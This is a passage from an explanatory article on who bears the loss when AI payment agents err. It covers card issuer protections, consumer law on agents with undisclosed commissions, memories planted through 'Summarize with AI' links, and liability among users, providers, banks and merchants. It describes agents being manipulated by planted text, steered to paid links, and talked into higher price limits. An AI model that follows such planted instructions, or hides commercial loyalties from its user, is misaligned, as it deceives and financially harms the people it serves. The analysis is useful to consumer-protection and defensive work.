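American Express has gone further, announcing on 14 April 2026 that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges related to "AI agent error", according to Payments Dive. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the protection to its US credit cards. The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit, and American Express must have received a record of the purchase the cardholder intended and authenticated.

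That record lets the company compare what the user asked for with what the agent bought, which is difficult for a bank that sees only a payment order. The promise wouldn't help with a UK invoice paid by bank transfer, or with an agent that types a card number into a website on its own. A cardholder should also check whether the list of eligible errors includes purchases caused by planted text, since following a thief's instructions is arguably more than an error.

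### Hidden commissions and planted memories

Payment law does little to help someone whose agent steered her to a poor product. If she agreed to use an expensive transfer service and it delivered the money, both the payment and the payee were the ones she approved. Her complaint is about the advice, so it falls under advertising and consumer law.

In the US, the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices by most companies outside banking, and the Dodd-Frank Act sets similar rules for large banks and providers of consumer financial services. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium thought it could be deceptive for an agent to claim to act for the consumer while having undisclosed loyalties to someone else, and unfair to hide that an agent buys only from certain merchants. In 2023 four US agencies, including the FTC, said that automated systems could break existing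 law.

These rules could plausibly apply to the money-radar skill, which disclosed its tracked links to the agent but didn't instruct it to tell the user. The FTC asks endorsers to disclose commissions in its Endorsement Guides, which supports the same conclusion. The publisher's best defence would be that the marketplace's audit page mentioned the links, but that defence is weak when the user asked the agent to recommend a bank and never saw the page.

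Planted memories fit the idea of deception even better, because the company behind a "Summarize with AI" button makes the assistant present an advertiser's request as the user's own preference. The company could argue that the full instruction was visible in the link, but few people read a web address before clicking a button for a summary. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a commercial purpose as a misleading omission if it affects what consumers decide to buy, and UK law has a similar rule.

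It isn't clear whether any regulator has acted on either practice. OpenClaw removed money-radar and banned its publisher, but it was enforcing its own marketplace policy. A regulator would first have to identify the publisher, who may be anonymous and abroad, and then show that the omission mattered to users.

A user who wants compensation also has to show what the steering cost her. Saved search results and quotes would let her compare the service she got with the best one available that day. Few people would bother to complain about a difference of £3 a month, so the harm will probably be under-reported.

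### Who should bear the loss

Making the user bear the loss is simple. She chose the agent and set its limits, and a guaranteed refund might tempt her to give it access to her whole balance. Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, head of the identity-checking company Nametag, as saying that banks already view authorised agents as the customer's responsibility. But a user can't inspect the model or see hidden text, so making her pay does little to make the model safer or reduce hidden text.

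The agent's provider can fix a weakness for every customer at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing £900. Each business's expected loss is 90p a year, so none has much reason to investigate. A provider that bore all the losses would expect to pay £9,000 a year, so a £5,000 repair that prevented them would pay for itself within the year. But providers facing this liability might charge more, refuse useful payments or exclude liability in their contracts, and the developer of a free agent may have no money to pay claims.

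Banks are the easiest source of a quick refund, and they can delay a payment to an unfamiliar account. But they can't see what the agent read, and a bank that had to cover every agent's mistakes might block outside agents. The APP scheme also suggests that bank liability compensates victims more reliably than it prevents fraud. APP fraud losses rose 19 percent to £576.4 million in 2025, and banks returned about 62 percent of that. These totals include cases outside the scheme, and losses might have been higher without it. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants technology and telecoms companies to take more responsibility because most of this fraud starts on their platforms and networks.

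A merchant should pay when its own text misled the agent, as in the demonstration where a seller talked an agent into an $80 limit for a $50 camera. This rule would give sellers a reason to describe their products honestly, but it wouldn't recover money from a fake shop that has disappeared. Honest merchants also fear refund claims for errors they couldn't have prevented, and might refuse orders from agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at UK online retailers and found that far more were paying attention to agents than felt they had the guidance to act.

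The best arrangement is probably for the bank to refund the customer first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. UK law already requires this for payment initiation services, which are companies that start payments from a customer's bank account. If the service is liable for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and the service must compensate the bank immediately. Under a similar rule for agents, the provider would compensate the bank if its agent broke a recorded limit, and the merchant would do so if its listing caused the error. The customer could bear a small fixed share of the loss, so that she still had a reason to set limits.

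No law yet requires this for agents in general. Before giving an agent access to money, a deployer should ask the agent's provider and the bank in writing who will cover the loss if planted text causes the agent to change a payee. If neither will, the deployer should cap the agent's monthly payments at an amount the deployer can afford to lose.
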